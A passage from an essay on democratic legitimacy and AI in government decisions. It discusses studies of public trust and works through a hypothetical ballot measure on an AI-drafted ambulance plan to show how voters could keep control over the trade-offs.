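Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a way to encourage this. An AI interviewer asked people about their personal experiences with policy topics, and an interactive display showed those experiences beside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 people all encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Using the display increased their trust, their understanding of others' views and how legitimate they found the decisions. Because the AI helped to convey other people's reasons, the result provides little evidence about whether losers would accept a policy whose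 reasons came from an AI.

People may also think a government decides well and still feel that they have lost control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a British survey experiment on AI in tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, measured the two separately, asking whether people could trust the government to act in citizens' best interests and whether "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". Someone could consistently agree with both statements, and an AI system that improved public services might increase trust without reducing the sense of lost control.

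Lafont discusses a study by Pow, van Dijk and Marien in which people were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's decision if they saw its members as like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for whether they liked the decision. Participants also wanted the assembly to include people from the opposing camp. An AI system can't resemble them in this way, so it may need to earn acceptance by other means.

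### A referendum on an AI-drafted plan

Suppose an AI system, instead of the planners, draws up the ambulance plan, and the county puts it on the ballot as Measure 20. Two parties that agree on little else endorse it because the AI's analysis shows it will cut the average wait by an eighth. Rosa trusts her party, and the rival party's endorsement reassures her.

She knows where her party stands on taxes and rents, but it has never said how it would weigh the city's minutes against the valley's. She therefore has no reason to expect its judgement to match hers on the issue that matters most in Measure 20, and her deference is blind in Lafont's sense even if it is well founded on most other questions. The rival's endorsement makes this harder to notice, because neither campaign has a reason to mention the valley. A supporter of the same party who lives in the city might still have voted Yes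 if he had studied the measure carefully. He would then meet the emulation standard, but Lafont would call his deference blind too if he never had a reason to expect the party's judgement to match his on that issue.

In Christiano's terms, the crucial choice came when somebody instructed the AI system to minimise the average wait. No voter approved that instruction. The ballot could return the choice to voters by stating in one line that ambulances would arrive 3 minutes sooner in the city and 15 minutes later in the valley. Rosa could then vote on the trade-off and leave the choice of sites to the AI.

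Danaher's worry remains if nobody can explain why the system closed one valley station and kept another. But residents can read the list of stations and the predicted waits, propose a different list, and ask how much it would add to the average wait. If they can do this before the vote, they can contest the plan without following the calculations behind it.

They would lose that chance if Measure 20 let the system move stations every month as demand changed. Voters, even those in the city, would then be approving decisions that nobody had made yet, and a family whose station closed in March could not vote against the closure. The county could restore some control by writing into the measure a 20-minute limit on each district's average wait, and by letting residents appeal closures to officials with the power to reverse them.
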